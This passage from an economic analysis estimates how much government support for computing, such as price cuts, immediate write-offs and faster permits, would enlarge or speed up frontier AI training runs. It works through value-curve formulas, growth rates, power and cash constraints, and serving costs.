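For runs in 2027, the middle estimate is that government support lowers the price a developer pays for computing by 2.6%, with a range of 0 to 5%. How much larger a run this justifies depends on how quickly the benefit of adding compute shrinks as the run grows.

### The formula

Suppose a run uses an amount of compute C at a price p per unit, and the finished model is worth V(C) to the company after the cost of serving customers. The company's profit on the run is V(C) − pC. It gains by adding compute as long as the next unit adds more to V than it costs, so the stopping point is where:

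Value of one more unit of compute = p

When p falls, the company can keep adding units until the value of the next one has fallen to the new price. If that value falls slowly, the company adds many more units before it stops.

Outsiders don't know any developer's value curve, but three simple shapes cover a wide range of possibilities.

The simplest formula for value is logarithmic, V = a × ln C, where each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value. One more unit is then worth a/C, so the company stops where that equals the price p, at C = a/p. A 10% price cut enlarges the run by 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is 1.11, and the company still spends the same amount.

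If value instead depends on loss, and loss falls as C^−α, the best run size is proportional to p^(−1/(1+α)). According to the survey of earlier research in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), published values of α differ because researchers get about 0.05 when they fit the whole loss and about 0.154 when they fit only the part that more compute can remove. The choice hardly matters here, because a 10% price cut enlarges the run by 11% with the lower value and 10% with the higher one.

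The hypothetical $100 million model introduced at the start has an α of 0.152, because each doubling of compute cuts its loss by a tenth. Its exact stopping point is $373 million. With a 10% discount, the company buys compute that would have cost $409 million and pays $368 million for it.

Value can also rise as a power of compute, V = a × C^b, with b between 0 and 1. The best size is then proportional to p^(−1/(1−b)), so it responds much more strongly to price. A 10% price cut enlarges the run by 23% if b is 0.5 and by 69% if b is 0.8.

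This last curve is plausible because a small improvement in a model can be worth a lot if it lets the model finish a job that the previous one always got wrong. A small improvement can also win customers from a rival, although a discount that every developer receives lets the rival train a larger model too.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao, 2026) combines scaling laws with a model of a profit-seeking developer. Hao finds that when compute is the limit, the best model size and amount of training data each rise almost in proportion to the number of operations a dollar buys. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so it rises with almost the square of operations per dollar, which is close to the result for b = 0.5.

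On this curve, a company at its stopping point spends a share b of the model's value on compute. If b were 0.8, training would take 80 cents of every dollar the model earned after serving costs, leaving only 20 cents for staff, data, failed experiments and profit.

### From percentages to days

Developers are enlarging their runs anyway, so the effect of support is easier to judge as time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. The conversion is:

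Days gained = 365 × ln(new size ÷ old size) ÷ ln(5)

| Price cut reaching the developer | Logarithmic value | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (middle estimate for 2027) | 3% larger, 6 days | 5% larger, 12 days | 14% larger, 30 days |
| 5% (upper estimate for 2027) | 5% larger, 12 days | 11% larger, 23 days | 29% larger, 58 days |
| 8.5% (all support reaches the developer) | 9% larger, 20 days | 19% larger, 40 days | 56% larger, 101 days |
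| 10% (for comparison) | 11% larger, 24 days | 23% larger, 48 days | 69% larger, 119 days |

Value that depends on loss gives almost the same results as the logarithmic column.

The 5-fold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gave the trend as 4- to 5-fold and noted that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. At 4.5-fold, the 10% cut still moves the stopping point by less than a month of growth on the logarithmic curve and by about four months with b = 0.8.

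If training compute grew more slowly, the same support would be worth more time. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI finds has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, developers would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold, and the 10% cut would be worth 30 days on the logarithmic curve and five months with b = 0.8. If training compute grew only as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips, 2.5-fold a year, the same cut would be worth six weeks and seven months respectively.

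It seems reasonable to call support decisive only if it moves the largest runs forward by at least six months. At 5-fold growth per year, that means making them 2.2 times as large, which takes a price cut of 55% on the logarithmic curve, 33% with b = 0.5 and 15% with b = 0.8. The highest net support rate among the sites compared earlier was 11%, before subtracting the suppliers' share.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

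Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the price of a given amount of performance falls by a third a year. At that rate, chipmakers take 81 days to match a one-time discount of 8.5% from government support, and 24 days to match one of 2.6%. The fall has been uneven, though, with the price almost flat until mid-2024 and then halving as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

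Rents can also rise. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. For a developer that rents its chips, this increase was more than three times the whole 8.5%.

Better training methods have the same effect as a lower price, because they produce the same result with less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the best public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they reduce it by a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

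With cheaper chips also counted, the price of a given result falls by almost two-thirds a year. At that rate, an 8.5% discount is worth about a month of ordinary progress, and a 2.6% discount about nine days.

These experiments used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of what a leading run uses. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for big models. But better model designs may matter more, since many of them are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down.

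The companies' own gains may be larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of 10-fold gains a year, which would make an 8.5% discount worth only 12 days of progress. He guesses that companies get such numbers by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Many methods work better in larger runs, so part of the gain comes from the extra compute. That complicates the comparison, because cheaper compute also makes new methods more useful, and the value of a run flattens more slowly as the run grows.

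The support looks even smaller next to the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the company's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. On the logarithmic curve, the full 8.5% makes a run 9% larger, which lowers the loss by 0.0044 for a model with a loss of 1 and an α of 0.05. OpenAI took 74 days to achieve that reduction at the old rate and 10 days at the new one. Even the 56% larger run, with b = 0.8, lowers the loss only as much as OpenAI now does in 51 days.

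The new rate may not last. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, since the same data show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Averaging the slow and fast periods gives a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, and the 9% larger run then equals about a month of progress at that rate.

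Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with published parameters. Among those with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as the scores of the best open models. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models. If it does, cheaper pretraining can speed up only part of the progress that customers notice.

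These growth rates also allow a rough check on b. Training compute grew 5-fold a year while its price fell by a factor of 1.49. If cheaper chips alone caused that growth, b would be about 0.75. If the 1.9-fold yearly gain in methods also made compute more valuable, b would be about 0.54.

Even 0.54 is probably too high, because developers were also earning far more, which gave them another reason to buy compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But shortages may have kept developers from growing as fast as they wanted, which would make the true b higher than the check suggests. The column for b = 0.5 is therefore a reasonable upper estimate, and 0.8 is an extreme case.

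### When power or chips are rationed

The formula assumes that a developer can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. Suppose instead that it has power for 100,000 chips and would use 130,000 if it could. A 10% discount raises the number it wants from 130,000 to 144,000, but it can still run only 100,000. On the logarithmic curve, the price could rise by 30% before the developer used fewer than 100,000. A permit or grid connection that brings power for another 10,000 chips enlarges the run by 10% without changing any prices.

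Some companies can't spend as much as they planned. The four biggest American buyers of AI equipment spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft nevertheless cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion. The Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 (2026) explains in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that some of the capacity Microsoft had ordered from outside suppliers arrived late, and that the company wasn't scaling back on purpose. A tax break wouldn't have sped up those deliveries, which left Microsoft's spending for the quarter at $45 billion, including leases, when it had planned about $50 billion.

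A single developer can still get around a shortage by paying more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves a lot for them to bid for. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, but xAI gave up the computing that Anthropic gained.

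A developer can also enlarge a training run by taking chips from its other work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the division of compute between training and serving as a choice, and the amount that goes to training determines how fast the largest run grows. The opportunity cost of a larger run is then what the developer would have earned by using the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. A sales tax exemption applies to a chip however it is used, so it gives the developer no reason to move chips from one use to another.

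If the availability of sites limits training runs, faster permits and connections can have a much larger effect than a discount. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 10% a month. If every leading site opened a month sooner, the largest run that fits on one site at a given date would be about 10% larger, and if they opened six months sooner, it would be 1.8 times as large. By comparison, the full 8.5% discount moves the stopping point forward by 20 days on the logarithmic curve.

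Saving six months would therefore be decisive only if a permit or a power connection is the last obstacle. There is good evidence that suitable sites are scarce. Epoch AI explains in its study of Anthropic's data centers that the company works with several developers because an empty plot can't replace a site that has a large power connection, finished grid studies, permits and equipment. There is weaker evidence that permits are the last obstacle, since a site also needs transformers, turbines and power plants. A developer that can split a run across several sites depends less on any one of them.

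Chips could become the limit as soon as power stops being one. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Chips already seem to be the limit in China, where Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### When cash is short

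A company with a fixed budget buys compute equal to its budget divided by the price, so a 10% discount gets it 11% more, the same as on the logarithmic curve. Unlike a company on that curve, however, it cares a great deal about when the money arrives.

One example is the immediate write-off for a 1 GW site with $44 billion of capital costs, including $30 billion of servers and networking. Under the ordinary schedule, the company deducts a fifth of the equipment's cost in the first year and saves $1.26 billion in tax. If it deducts the full cost at once, it saves $6.3 billion. Its first-year spending after tax savings falls from $42.7 billion to $37.7 billion, so the same cash pays for 13% more.

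Over the life of the site, the write-off is worth only 2.4% of the cost, because the company pays more tax in later years. But as long as the company buys more equipment each year than the year before, its new deductions exceed those it has already used up, so it keeps paying less tax each year than it would without the write-off.

Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and brought in $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

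In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending, growing 70% a year, would overtake operating cash flow, growing 23% a year, around the third quarter. Based on each company's own trend, it expected this to happen at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both companies' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a $5.2 billion European fine. Amazon had the largest shortfall, $33.5 billion, while Microsoft's operating cash flow still exceeded its capital spending by $18.6 billion.

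A company with a shortfall can still build if it can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October. The five companies also paid their shareholders $50.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, some of which they could have spent on data centers.

Anthropic is a harder test because it has a much shorter record. When it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the program. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for Google's AI chips and will release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying.

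The largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%. Lenders therefore accepted some of the risk of Anthropic failing, at an interest rate that is high but not prohibitive. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have an interest in attracting investors, but capital may also be their main bottleneck. A smaller company without backing from a company like Google or Broadcom will find it harder to borrow billions of dollars against future rent.

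For a company that can borrow, early tax relief is worth the interest it saves. The immediate write-off on $30 billion of equipment is worth about $0.6 billion at an interest rate of 5.75%, and $0.86 billion at the 9% return used earlier. The write-off is worth $1.6 billion to a company so short of money that it requires a 20% return.

The company gets that higher value only if it badly needs cash and has $30 billion of profit to deduct the equipment from. Few companies meet both conditions, because those with such large profits can usually borrow cheaply.

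Cash may become a tighter limit later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. At Anthropic's rate, about three weeks of growth adds as much to the budget as an 8.5% discount would. Companies can't keep this up indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, growing 4-fold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If lenders refused to finance that much, upfront tax relief would have a larger effect on how much companies build than it does now.

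### When serving gets cheaper too

A discount on computing also lowers the cost of running the finished model for customers. If the company makes more profit on each answer, a better model is worth more to it, which gives it a second reason to enlarge the training run.

Serving costs already strongly influence training. Patel and Han write that companies train leading models on up to 100 times more data than would give the lowest loss for the training budget. The extra training lets them use a smaller model, which needs less compute for each answer. A discount that covers training and serving equally doesn't change this trade-off, but it raises the profit on each answer.

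Suppose a model brings in $10 billion and costs $5 billion to serve. An 8.5% discount saves $425 million on serving, so the value left to pay for training rises by 8.5%. On the logarithmic curve, the company enlarges its run by 19% instead of 9%, which equals 39 days of growth. With b = 0.8, it enlarges the run by 134% instead of 56%, which equals more than six months of growth. In that case, a discount of just over 8% would count as decisive.

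This is the strongest case for price support, but it depends on three conditions all being true. First, b has to be near the extreme that past growth is evidence against. Second, the company has to keep the savings on serving, though competitors with the same discount would probably cut their prices. If prices fell, increased use would preserve part of the effect. Third, the company has to receive nearly the whole 8.5%, which is likely only if it gets special terms that its rivals can't. With the 2.6% that reaches buyers in the middle estimate, the gain is 12 days on the logarithmic curve and about two months with b = 0.8.

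### All or nothing

Companies can't always adjust the size of a run in small steps. They may have to decide whether to build a whole campus, or whether to train a new flagship model at all. In the invented example from the start, a company that could enlarge its run only by doubling it would buy no extra compute with a 10% discount but twice as much with a 40% discount.

Support changes the decision to build such a project only if the project is worth slightly less than it would cost without support. If the values of proposed projects were spread evenly between half their cost and twice their cost, an 8.5% discount would change the decision for about one in 18 projects, and a 2.6% discount for about one in 58. The effect on those few projects would be large, but the average effect on the industry would be small.

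Few projects in late 2026 seem close enough to breaking even for government support to determine whether they are built. At half the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a new 100 MW site would still earn $1.2 billion in its first year, compared with an annualized cost of $0.93 billion without government support or charges. A company would build it with or without the support, if it could get the power and chips. If rents fell by another 25%, the site would earn $0.90 billion. That would cover the $0.85 billion it costs with today's support but not the full $0.93 billion, so a company would build it only with the tax breaks.
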